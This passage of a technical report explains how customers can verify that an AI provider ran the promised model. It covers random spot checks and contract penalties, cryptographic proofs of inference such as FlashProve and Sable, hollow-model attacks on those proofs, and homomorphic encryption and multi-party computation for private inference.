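Random checks work against a provider that cheats regularly, but they rarely catch a single altered answer. If one answer in 10,000 is false, 300 checks have about a 3% chance of finding it. Random checks are also inefficient when the provider alters answers only on a narrow subject. Anthropic estimated that its limits on Fable 5 affected 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, even a checker with the model's weights would have needed about 10,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding a limited answer. Somebody who asked Fable 5 to design a training pipeline would probably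 have found one much sooner. Customers should therefore add checks on subjects where the provider has a reason to interfere.

The formula also holds only if the provider can't tell which answers the customer will check. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how a project that trained a model on strangers' machines handled this. The machines had to send TOPLOC fingerprints for all their work, and the project could then check a random selection, rewarding valid batches and penalising invalid ones. Sending tests from a separate account, or always at temperature zero, gives the provider a way to recognise them.

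### How large the penalty must be

A provider that acts only on money will stop cheating if it expects to lose more than it gains. If *D* is the probability of detection, *P* the penalty and *G* the gain, the condition is:

*D* × *P* > *G*

Suppose the provider saves 2,500 dollars by substituting 5% of a month's answers, and the customer checks 20 of the month's answers at random. The probability of detection is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64. To make substitution unprofitable, the penalty must exceed 2,500 ÷ 0.64, which is about 3,900 dollars. Checking 60 answers would raise the probability to about 0.95 and lower the required penalty to about 2,600 dollars.

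However, a fixed penalty of 3,900 dollars wouldn't stop a provider that cheats on a larger scale. If the saving grows in proportion to the number of answers replaced, a provider that replaces every answer saves 50,000 dollars. The customer is certain to notice, but the provider still keeps 46,100 dollars after paying the penalty.

| Share of answers substituted | Provider's gain | Chance of detection with 20 checks | Penalty must exceed |
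|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 | 0.18 | $2,700 |
| 5% | $2,500 | 0.64 | $3,900 |
| 20% | $10,000 | 0.99 | $10,100 |
| 100% | $50,000 | 1.00 | $50,000 |

The contract should therefore either set a penalty that rises with the share of failed checks or let the customer reclaim its fees for the whole period. A provider that values its reputation also stands to lose other customers, which adds to the contractual penalty.

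Checkers also need an incentive to do their job. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) points out that if providers are nearly always honest, a paid checker can save effort by approving everything without checking it. In its design for a network of independent machines, checkers put down a deposit, commit to their results, and must then reveal activations at randomly chosen points. A checker that never ran the model can't supply these activations and loses money. A customer that hires an auditor could test it more simply by occasionally including an answer the customer knows to be wrong.

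### What false alarms do to the calculation

Honest providers sometimes fail a check. Karvonen and colleagues found that one honest set-up with different inference software deviated from the reference about as much as one with compressed working memory. Because providers legitimately use different settings, *API-TAIL* tested 26 honest services that host two open models. It reports that competing tests, once adjusted to accept the same range of settings, had no power to detect 10% substitution from 200 requests.

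If each check wrongly fails an honest answer 1% of the time, an honest provider that faces 300 checks has a 95% chance of failing at least one. If the checks never gave false alarms, 300 of them would have the same chance of catching a provider that substitutes 1% of its answers. A contract that treats one failure as proof of cheating would therefore punish nearly every honest provider.

The customer can instead act only after several failures. In 300 checks, an honest provider averages three failures, and one that substitutes 1% of its answers averages about six. If the customer acts at seven failures, it wrongly accuses the honest provider 3% of the time but catches the dishonest one only 39% of the time. To catch the dishonest provider more than 90% of the time without accusing honest ones more often, the customer would need about 1,500 checks, acting at 23 failures.

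False alarms also raise the penalty needed to deter cheating. An honest provider may also have to pay, so deterrence depends on the difference between its probability of paying and a cheating provider's. In the example with 20 checks, suppose one failure triggers the penalty. The provider that substitutes 5% pays with probability 0.71, and the honest one with probability 0.18. The penalty must then exceed 2,500 ÷ 0.52, or about 4,800 dollars. With that penalty, the honest provider would expect to lose about 870 dollars a month, and would either refuse the clause or add the cost to its price.

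A customer can avoid much of this by treating a failed check as a reason to test again, either with a longer request or by replaying the answer on the same type of GPU and software as the provider's. Repeating the original test doesn't help if a hardware difference caused the failure, because the second test will fail for the same reason. The two sides should also agree beforehand which number formats, inference software and GPUs count as the model the customer ordered. Otherwise, a provider that uses mild compression can argue that the difference is only noise.

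## Requiring a cryptographic proof that the right model ran

A firm that buys answers from a closed model can't run the most reliable checks on a sample of them, because those checks require the model's weights. With a cryptographic proof, the firm doesn't need the weights. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights and later sends a proof with an answer. The firm can then check on an ordinary computer that the committed model produced that answer. Making the proof takes the provider far longer than producing the answer.

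### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

A language model spends most of its time multiplying pairs of large matrices (tables of numbers), one holding weights and the other activations. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check such a product.

Suppose the weights are a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the activations are a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the provider returns 51 instead of 50. The customer picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and does three small calculations:

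1. B times (2, 3) gives 5×2 + 6×3 = 28 and 7×2 + 8×3 = 38.
2. A times (28, 38) gives 1×28 + 2×38 = 104 and 3×28 + 4×38 = 236.
3. The returned product times (2, 3) gives 19×2 + 22×3 = 104 and 43×2 + 51×3 = 239.

If the product were right, steps 2 and 3 would agree. They give 236 and 239, so the customer knows that the product is wrong without calculating the right one. The check would miss this error only if the second random number were 0. If the customer draws each number from a million possibilities, any wrong product passes at most one time in a million.

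The provider must not know the random numbers in advance. If it knew that the customer would use 2 and 3, it could return (46, 48) as the second row, since 46×2 + 48×3 is also 236.

For matrices this small, the check takes 12 multiplications and the ordinary method only 8. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the ordinary method needs about 69 billion multiplications and the check about 50 million, roughly 1,400 times fewer.

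*Maverick* (2026) describes a system that appears to use this idea directly. (The name is unrelated to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the model used in the tests.) The customer's computer hands the large multiplications to the server and checks each result against short random summaries of the weights. The model's weights are about 400 GB, but the customer's computer stores only 3.3 GB, and the server does no work beyond ordinary inference. Somebody who has the weights must prepare the summaries, so the method suits the hospital with its open-weight model better than the firm.

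### Checking a long sum in a few rounds

A firm without the weights can't carry out step 2 of Freivalds' test, because that step uses the weight matrix A. Most proof systems for language models therefore rely on a related method called sumcheck. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that sumcheck tests whether a very long sum has its claimed value, and that every entry of a matrix product is such a sum.

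The top-left entry of the example is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. The provider turns the two weights into a formula, a(x) = 1 + x, which gives 1 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1. It does the same for the activations with b(x) = 5 + 2x. Multiplying the formulas gives:

p(x) = a(x) × b(x) = 2x² + 7x + 5

The provider sends p(x) to the customer, who checks that p(0) + p(1) = 5 + 14 = 19. The customer then picks a random number, say 3, and checks that p(3), which is 44, equals a(3) × b(3) = 4 × 11.

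To claim 20, the provider would have to send a different formula, such as 2x² + 8x + 5. It passes the first check (5 + 15 = 20) but gives 47 at x = 3. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two values of x, so checking at a random x from a large range almost always exposes a false claim.

Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of two terms takes one round and a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12. At the end, the customer needs only one value derived from the weights (here a(3) = 4) and one derived from the activations (b(3) = 11). The activations came out of the previous layer, so the provider proves the second value with another sumcheck. This repeats layer by layer back to the prompt, which the customer already knows.

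Some steps in a model, such as the function that turns scores into probabilities, aren't sums of products. For these, the provider publishes a table of every valid input-output pair and proves that each pair it used is in the table.

### Adding the commitment and hiding the weights

The customer still needs to know that a(3) = 4 holds for the real weights. The provider therefore commits to the weights beforehand, usually with a Merkle root as in Wang's scheme. Before committing, it encodes the weights so that it can later prove the value at any random point the customer chooses.

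In practice, the provider computes each "random" number by hashing everything it has sent so far, so the two sides don't exchange messages in every round. The provider can't know the number before it has fixed its answer, and anybody can check the finished proof later.

A proof built this way leaks information about the weights. If one proof reveals that a(3) = 4 and another that a(5) = 6, the customer can work out that the formula is 1 + x and the weights are 1 and 2. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) estimates that about 19,000 proofs from its system would reveal all of a model's weights.

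A zero-knowledge proof prevents the leak by mixing in random numbers that only the provider knows. For example, the provider can replace a(x) with a(x) + s × x × (x − 1), where s is a secret random number. The added term is zero at 0 and 1, so the sum is still 19. At 3 the customer sees 4 + 6s, which reveals nothing about the weights as long as s stays secret. Each opened value uses up some of this randomness, so the provider has to commit again after a certain number of proofs.

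### Why proving costs so much, and how far the cost has fallen

The provider's proof has to cover every intermediate value in the computation as well as the result. Solberg's system commits to about 600 billion numbers to prove the computation for one text of 16,384 tokens. Encoding and hashing these numbers takes time, and they don't fit in the GPU's memory, so the program has to work through the model one layer at a time.

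The arithmetic is slower too. GPUs are fastest with low-precision numbers, but proofs use whole numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a fixed prime. If the prime were 7, then 5 + 4 would equal 2. This could allow fraud, because a false equation can become true when only the remainders are compared. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, and much of his paper shows that no quantity in the proof can grow large enough to wrap around it.

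In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) claims the first proof of every token in a generated reply. It proved replies from two very small models at up to 174 tokens a minute, and reached 1,855 a minute by dividing the work among several machines. Solberg's Sable proves 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds. By his estimate, this is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token than zkLLM.

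| System | Model | Machine | Time per token | Hides the weights from the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | One A100 GPU | 0.39 s | Yes |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | 0.70 s | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 0.023 s | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 GPU | 0.009 s | Yes |

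Xia and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, since the systems differ in hardware, security level and numerical precision. FlashProve's lead over Sable also depends heavily on the type of model. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for any one token. Solberg calculates that the two systems take about the same time per weight used.

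Even with Sable, proving a text takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 MB, compared with less than 0.2 MB for zkLLM. Solberg thinks a proof that large would suit an auditor but is impractical to send with every reply. He puts the cost of rented GPU time at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

### Anthropic's FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve as open-source research code on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They tested it on a version of Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had compressed to 4 bits per weight.

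The provider first commits to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 GPU with 24 CPU cores then proves about 110 tokens per second. The customer downloads the 6.5 MB commitment once, then an 18.78 MB proof for each request of 1,024 tokens. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, or 21 seconds on one, and needs no GPU.

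The 110 tokens include the prompt, and the figure depends on proving many requests together. Solberg reports batches of 24 requests, each of which would take about 220 seconds at that speed, or a little over 9 seconds of GPU time per request. *Maverick* reports 58.8 seconds for a single FlashProve proof, presumably for a request proved by itself.

Anthropic compared the proving time with how long vLLM, a widely used inference program, took to process the same text on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long across the runs and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, points out that the vLLM time covers only processing a prompt. Generating text takes more GPU time per token, so the overhead relative to a typical request would be smaller.

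Earlier systems were much slower on models of this size. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that one of them, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens from the same model. The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model, but it hasn't published its code.

Anthropic suggests that independent evaluators could use FlashProve to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. Pour Demain's trial audit did not confirm this. A regulator could also use it to check that a company serves only approved models.

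### What FlashProve's proof leaves out

FlashProve handles only mixture-of-experts models and at most 1,024 tokens at a time, perhaps 750 words of English. A contract that a firm sends to a model is usually longer. Sable has reached 16,384 tokens, but at that length about half its work goes into attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the earlier ones, and that work grows with the square of the length.

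A more serious difficulty is that FlashProve's proof covers a whole-number version of the model that always picks the highest-scoring token, while real services use floating-point arithmetic and usually add some randomness. Solberg reports that the whole-number model's choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, if the differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match at every position less than once in a thousand times (0.932^100 ≈ 0.0009). Consistent with this, Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the whole-number model at every position.

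A provider that wants to prove its answers therefore has to serve the whole-number model to its customers. Solberg wrote a program that does this for Sable's model. For a single user, it generated text as fast as an ordinary 8-bit version. For 32 users at once, it generated text at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed and processed their prompts 2.7 times more slowly. Its most likely next token matched the original 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

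FlashProve also offers a looser rule that accepts tokens other than the top choice, within set limits. Ticong notes that satisfying this rule doesn't show how the text was generated. A cheaper model could write a reply that stays within the limits, much as it could with activation fingerprints.

The strict rule also has gaps. By default, a proof checks only one generated token and covers only the positions selected for checking. Solberg adds that FlashProve would accept a reply the provider had cut short, because the shortened text is also a valid reply. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops and any random choices, which depend on a number from the customer that the provider can't choose.

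The guarantee also depends on code. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol accepts only true statements and hides the weights. The team supplies two programs for checking proofs. The slow one, written in Lean, comes with a formal guarantee. The fast one, written in C++, doesn't, but it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. Customers can use the fast program and keep the slow one for disputes. Nobody has formally verified the program that makes the proofs. A bug there shouldn't let a false proof through, but it could leak the weights. Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes might reveal something about the weights, and this version doesn't address that risk.

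The firm also needs the right commitment. If it gets the commitment from the reseller it is checking, the reseller can commit to a cheaper model and send valid proofs for that model. The firm should get the commitment from the model's developer or from an evaluator who tested the model. If the firm is checking the developer itself, the commitment shows only that the model hasn't changed since the firm or an evaluator tested it.

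Such a proof is still worth having, because several of the methods behind Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 would have made a proof against the original model fail. A changed prompt is harder to detect, because the customer must know the full input to check FlashProve's proof and a closed service normally keeps its system prompt secret.

Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) points out that the provider makes the proof after sending the reply, so a customer may act on an altered answer before the check fails. A firm whose AI agent can send payments should hold the payment until the proof arrives. Anthropic describes the FlashProve code as a research artifact that it doesn't maintain, and has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

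### Proving one request in a thousand

Proving every request would take at least 72 times as much GPU time as processing the prompts, which few customers would pay for. The two sides can instead agree that the customer will pick one request in 1,000 at random after the replies have arrived. Using Anthropic's two figures for the overhead:

- 72 ÷ 1,000 = 7.2% more GPU time
- 94 ÷ 1,000 = 9.4% more GPU time

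A service with 1,000 GPUs would need 72 to 94 more to generate proofs for a sample of its requests. NVIDIA's worst result for confidential mode implies about the same number, 81, but that mode covers every request and is also meant to protect secrets. Unlike confidential mode, the proofs don't depend on a chip maker's keys.

The proofs could add less than this, because Karvonen and colleagues' figures for other models suggest that generating a token costs three to five times as much as reading one. If a service spent nearly all its time generating text, the extra cost would be about 1.4% (72 ÷ 5 ÷ 1,000) to 3.1% (94 ÷ 3 ÷ 1,000). But the provider doesn't know which request the customer will pick, so it must serve all 1,000 from the whole-number model. If that model ran at 79% of normal speed, as Solberg's did with 32 users, the provider would need about 27% more GPUs for generation, far more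 than the proofs add.

At this rate, a firm would have to send 300,000 requests to get the 300 proofs needed to catch a provider that substitutes 1% of its answers. A firm that sends 10,000 a month would get only 10 proofs, and even a provider that substituted 5% of its answers would have a 60% chance of going undetected that month. If the firm asked for 60 proofs instead, it would catch that provider about 95% of the time. Once the provider has made the commitment, those 60 proofs would take less than ten minutes of GPU time.

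Proofs have a large advantage over the statistical checks because false alarms should be very rare. Apart from software faults, a provider that serves the committed whole-number model can always produce a valid proof, so the customer doesn't have to wait for several failures before acting. The contract should require the provider to sign each reply, so that it can't later deny having sent it, and should treat a missing proof as a failed one.

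### Proofs that check only part of the computation

Providers can also save time by proving only a sample of the steps within each answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider records every intermediate value of the computation in a Merkle tree and sends the checker the root. The checker then picks random paths through the computation, and the provider reveals the values along them so that the checker can redo those steps. On Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, this cut the proving time from minutes to milliseconds. However, cheating can go undetected because the paths may miss the steps where it happened. Revealing the values in the clear also shows the checker some of the model's internal values, which matters if the model is secret.

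*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies sampling to ordinary floating-point inference. The provider commits to the weights, the number format, the hidden system prompt and the rule for choosing tokens. The inference program runs unmodified while a small addition records its intermediate results. Afterwards, the provider proves randomly chosen pieces of the computation. Each piece passes if its output lies within the rounding error that the hardware could produce in an honest run. Rounding errors don't build up from one piece to the next, because each check starts from the inputs that the program used.

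This would remove FlashProve's largest practical obstacle, but the default settings let a provider skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, in every response and still pass every time. Song argues that common frauds affect more of the work than this. For example, a provider that routes a request to a cheaper model gets nearly every piece wrong.

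The number of samples depends on how much bad computation is tolerated. If half the computation is bad, each sample has at least a 50% chance of hitting a bad piece, so the chance that 105 samples all miss is at most 0.5^105. The provider chooses the samples by hashing its own data, so it could keep making trivial changes and rehashing until the samples miss every bad piece. Song allows for 2^64 attempts, which raises the chance of success to about 2^64 × 2^−105 = 2^−41, or less than one in a trillion. Three separate groups of 105 samples make 315 in all. If the random choice comes from outside the provider, 153 samples are enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee.

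| Share of cheating tolerated | Samples | Proving cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 50% | 315 | 1 |
| Just under 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| Just under 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| Just under 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Even with a lower threshold, a provider can save computation on a long text by ignoring the earlier tokens that matter least, because the change in the output may be no larger than a rounding error. On a small model, Song found that a provider could save at most 19% to 37% of the computation this way with texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, even with an additional check. His analysis excludes some frauds designed to exploit the proof system, one of which he estimates could save about 70% of the work of processing a prompt.

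The system is at an early stage. Song took 450 seconds on one GPU to prove a response from a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and he hasn't finished the argument that this faster version hides the provider's secrets. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher. But Song makes a good case against FlashProve's approach, arguing that an honest provider serving floating-point answers will sometimes fail to produce a proof, and that the failure reveals something about the hidden computation.

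### A valid proof for a hollow model

A proof also doesn't show how much computing the provider did. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a provider that advertises a large model but builds it around a much smaller one. The provider fills the extra layers with weights that pass their input through almost unchanged, and widens other layers without using the added space. It commits to all these weights but runs only the small model to answer requests. It can produce valid proofs because the full model would have given the same answers.

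The proofs are strictly correct, and Gong and colleagues stress that their work doesn't break the cryptography. They write that "proof of correct inference is not proof of large-model execution". They found that two cryptocurrency companies, Ledger and CoinGecko, suggest in public explanations that such proofs confirm a model's size.

The attack works only when the weights are secret. The hospital can compare the commitment with the developer's published weights, so the provider can't pad the model. The firm that uses a closed model is exposed, but the harm is limited because it still gets the same model every time and its test results remain valid. It loses money if the price depends on the advertised size, so it should pay for the quality it measured rather than for the number of weights.

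Regulators have more reason to worry, because a rule that sets quotas or duties by a model's size can't rely on a proof of inference to establish that size.

### Proofs of fine-tuning and training

A proof of training has to cover everything in inference, plus computing the gradients (the directions in which to change the weights) and updating the weights. So far, researchers have mostly proved the fine-tuning of LoRA adapters, which leaves the large base model unchanged.

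Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU to prove one fine-tuning step for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the hospital paid a provider to fine-tune such a model for 1,000 steps, the training would take a few minutes and the proof 34 to 69 hours. Another system, VFT, needs 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, or about 5 to 9 hours for the same run, and can combine the proofs of all the steps into one certificate. The hospital could afford either for an important model, but it might prefer Verde's much cheaper comparison of two providers if it is willing to give a second company the patient data.

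This kind of proof shows that the provider trained on the data it committed to and followed the agreed procedure. It doesn't show that the data was good, so the hospital has to check that the commitment matches the files it sent.

Other systems prove narrower claims. VeriDP proves that each training step limited the influence of individual records and added the promised noise, which protects the people in the data. It takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per record on one processor core, but has only been demonstrated on models with up to 11.2 million weights. zkLLMPoT proves how well a finished model performs on examples chosen by an auditor, and the work this takes doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a model with 13 billion weights and one text of 512 tokens, proving the parts of the computation it covers took 131 seconds. A model could pass this test even if it wasn't trained the way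 the customer ordered.

None of this comes close to proving the full training of a frontier model. If a proof takes 1,000 times as long as the work, a developer training on tens of thousands of GPUs could not realistically produce one. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a conference report from the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions groups that want to prove only how much computing a training run used, which could help with agreements to limit large models. These groups would have to deal with the problem that Gong and colleagues found, since a developer might satisfy the proof without doing the work.

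The same report gives a more optimistic outlook for inference and describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible within the coming years. Another improvement as large as the one from zkLLM to Sable would reduce FlashProve's overhead to about twice the cost of processing the prompt. But part of the earlier gain came from newer GPUs, and the easiest savings may already have been made.

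### What the operator of the machines still sees

The term "zero knowledge" can mislead a customer who wants privacy. The proof hides the weights from the person who checks it, but the machine that makes it must have the weights, the prompt and every intermediate value in readable form. Song states this in his threat model, in which the provider "holds all weights, keys and user data".

A proof confirms to the hospital that the right model read the patient's notes, but it doesn't stop the provider's administrators from reading them. Because the hospital has the weights, it can usually get similar assurance more cheaply by replaying invented cases. It might still want a proof for a decision that could end up in court, because an expert can check the proof years later without a GPU. If the hospital uses Sable, it should ask for its own separate proofs, because Sable can prove several customers'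 requests in one batch, and that proof would reveal the prompts to everyone who checks it.

The firm gains the most from the proofs, but it depends on the seller to make them. Even with a proof, the company that hosts the seller's model can read the firm's prompts.

A developer with secret weights gains the least from such a proof, because it can check answers with its own copy of the model and mainly fears theft. A competitor that hosts the model could send a valid proof with every answer while copying the weights. The developer could have the provider run the proving program inside a protected hardware environment, which would keep the weights secret while the proof showed that the right model ran. If somebody then stole the attestation key, the proofs would still reveal a swapped model, but the weights would be exposed.

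## Computing on data the provider cannot read

A proof of inference shows which model answered, but the provider can still read the prompt. Two cryptographic methods prevent this. With homomorphic encryption, the provider computes on ciphertext and returns a result that only the customer can decrypt. With multi-party computation, the customer splits its data between several providers so that no single provider's share reveals anything on its own. With either method, a provider that opened the server or stole the chip's signing key would still not find a readable prompt.

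### Calculating with encrypted numbers

A toy scheme shows how arithmetic on ciphertext can work. The customer keeps a secret key, 1,001. To encrypt a digit, it multiplies the key by a random number, adds a random multiple of ten, and adds the digit:

- 2 becomes 1,001 × 52 + 10 + 2 = 52,064.
- 4 becomes 1,001 × 38 + 20 + 4 = 38,062.

The provider adds the two ciphertexts and returns 90,126. The customer divides this by 1,001, gets a remainder of 36, and reads its last digit, 6, which is 2 + 4. If the provider multiplies the ciphertexts instead, the remainder is 288, and its last digit is 8, which is 2 × 4.

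The remainders grow quickly, from 12 and 24 to 288. Multiplying by another encrypted 4 would give 6,912, which is larger than the key. The remainder would then be 906, so the customer would read 6 instead of 2, the last digit of 2 × 4 × 4 = 32. Real schemes use far larger numbers and reset this growth before it spoils the result, but the reset is slow. A neural network needs many resets because it does many multiplications in a row. Steps that aren't sums or products have to be approximated with more multiplications.

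THOR, a 2024 system, took about 10 minutes on a GPU to pass 128 tokens through BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights, according to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026). *ENSI* (2025) describes a run with 2,048 tokens and a LLaMA-3 model cut down to 700 million weights, which it calls the largest known scale of secure inference. Its timings are averages over 32 inputs processed together, so a customer with a single request would wait longer than the reported times.

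### Splitting three numbers between two providers

Suppose a hospital wants two providers, A and B, to add 12, 30 and 25 without learning any of them. All parties keep only the last three digits of each result. For each number, the hospital gives A a random share and gives B the share that makes the two add up to the number.

| Number | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 470 | 542 |
| 30 | 815 | 215 |
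| 25 | 640 | 385 |
| Total | 925 | 142 |

Each provider adds its own column. The hospital adds the providers' totals, gets 1,067, and keeps the last three digits, which gives 67. Provider A's share of the first number is 470, and that share would have been just as likely if the number had been 900.

The providers can also multiply hidden activations by a public weight matrix without exchanging any messages. With weights of 2, 1 and 3, A calculates 675 and B calculates 454, which add up to 1,129. The last three digits, 129, are the correct answer (24 + 30 + 75).

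### Why the other steps cost more

Attention multiplies one hidden number by another. The product depends on provider A's share of the first number times provider B's share of the second, which neither provider can calculate alone.

The usual solution uses random numbers prepared beforehand. To multiply 6 by 7, the providers might hold shares of 2, of 4, and of their product, 8. They disclose two differences, 6 − 2 = 4 and 7 − 4 = 3. These reveal nothing about the 6 or the 7 as long as the 2 and the 4 stay secret. The providers can then compute shares of the answer, 8 + 4×4 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 42. Every multiplication takes a message each way and uses up one prepared set.

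Comparisons are harder still. Many steps in a network depend on whether a number is positive or which range it falls in, and A can't tell from 470 whether the hidden number is large or small. Fast systems have the providers reveal the sum of the number and a random mask, then use prepared keys that give each of them half of the answer. Every value needs its own mask, because subtracting two values with the same mask would reveal the difference between the originals.

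Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) write in *FuseFSS* that these non-linear steps and the rounding after each multiplication now account for most of the remaining overhead. By handling them all with the same two operations, they made private inference 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as in SIGMA, the leading system of this kind.

### Times and traffic for language models

Ma and colleagues processed 128 tokens with BERT-large, which has about 340 million weights, in 3.0 seconds on two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. The providers exchanged 2.4 GB during the run and used up 37 GB of keys. Sending those keys over a 1 Gb/s connection would take about five minutes, though they can be sent in advance. If the party that makes the keys colluded with either provider, the two could read the input, so the hospital might prefer to make the keys itself.

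Pal and colleagues measured SIGMA on Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, using an A100 GPU and a prompt of 131 tokens. One token of output took 22.1 seconds, and a 100-token reply took 2,260 seconds (about 38 minutes). *Inference economics of language models* (2025) uses 400 tokens per second as the ordinary speed for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which would produce the same reply in a quarter of a second, about 9,000 times faster. Commercial services probably use faster hardware than one A100, but even if their hardware were ten times faster, SIGMA would still take about 900 times as long as ordinary inference on the same hardware.

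### What these methods assume about the providers

Multi-party computation no longer protects the data if the providers pool their shares. A hospital should therefore choose companies with different owners and make sure that no single government can compel them all. It should also check where they run their machines, because if two providers rent from the same cloud, one administrator may be able to reach both shares. Homomorphic encryption avoids this problem because only the customer has the key.

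A scheme that hides the user's data may not hide the model's weights. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public, which suits a hospital using an open-weight model. Providers can hold secret shares of the weights too, but then multiplying by a weight means multiplying two hidden numbers, which takes more work. With homomorphic encryption, a seller can run its secret model on a firm's encrypted prompt without either learning the other's secret, though whoever hosts the seller's model can still read the weights.

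Neither method guarantees a correct result by default. If A returned 930 instead of 925 in the example, the hospital would get 72 and have no way to notice the error. A provider working on ciphertext could also run a smaller model than agreed without the customer noticing.

### Hidden test tokens

In a February 2026 paper, Pal and colleagues check the provider's answer by hiding tests in a prompt the provider can't read. The customer inserts three test tokens at random positions and sets the model's attention so that the test tokens and the prompt don't affect each other. A trusted party has already calculated the scores that the right model gives for many such triplets, and the customer compares the provider's scores with these. The provider can't tell which tokens are tests, so it can't treat them differently.

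In the experiments, honest runs differed by at most 10.9 on the measure used, while the closest altered model, which had received one further training step, differed by 471.

This check has a gap under multi-party computation, which hides the tokens but not how many there are. If a provider leaves out one position of a 131-token input, there is a 98% chance that none of the three tests catches it. The provider saves almost no work this way, but the omission could reverse the input's meaning if the missing token is "not".

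A second version closes the gap by mixing one of 100 secret patterns into the prompt. A small trained program reads the pattern back at every position of the output. A provider that skipped a position would have only a 1% chance of guessing the pattern. But the program is only about 99% accurate on honest output, and the customer accepts a reply only if every position matches. If the errors were independent, an honest provider would pass only 28% of the time on a 128-token prompt (0.99^128). The customer could tolerate a few mismatches, but then the provider could skip a few positions. The team tested the program on a model with 1 billion weights, much smaller than the one used for timing.

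The 22.1 seconds for Llama-2 include this second check. The proof system zkLLM took 369.7 seconds for the same job, and Pal and colleagues put the speedup at about 15 times across reply lengths. They also report 22.2 seconds over a 305 Mb/s connection, but that figure probably leaves out the traffic between the providers, because even the 2.4 GB for BERT-large would take about a minute to send at that speed.

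The comparison is also out of date. The private run took about 0.17 seconds per token of input. According to *Maverick*, Anthropic's newer FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one new token after a 1,024-token prompt, using the much larger Llama 4. That is about 0.06 seconds per token of input, although on a newer GPU and with the prompt visible to the provider. The guarantees differ too. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the hidden-token check as probabilistic rather than cryptographically binding. The check needs public weights, a trusted party to prepare it, and providers that don't all collude.

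### Maverick's private mode

*Maverick*, from September 2026, needs only one provider. Its checks on matrix products also work when the customer hides the inputs. Suppose the weight is 3 and the customer's number is 12. The customer adds a mask of 470 and sends 482. The server returns 3 × 482 = 1,446, and the customer subtracts 3 × 470 = 1,410 to get 36, which is 3 × 12.

Calculating 3 × 470 is as much work as calculating 3 × 12, so masking saves nothing unless the customer can remove the mask with little computation. Maverick multiplies the weights by a large set of public lists of numbers once, in advance, and stores the products. The customer builds each mask from a secret selection of these lists and adds up the matching products. For a matrix with 16,384 columns, the mask combines 154 of 131,072 lists. The method is private if nobody can distinguish such a mask from random numbers, a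 standard assumption in cryptography.

For a matrix of that size, the customer's work, including the check, took 7.3 milliseconds, and the full multiplication took 135 milliseconds. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns or fewer, outsourcing was slower than doing the work locally.

The customer does the non-linear steps itself on readable numbers, which avoids the most demanding part of multi-party computation, but it has to wait for the server after every matrix product. Qwen3 with 32 billion weights needs 257 of these exchanges per token, so a connection with a 10-millisecond round trip would add about 2.6 seconds per token.

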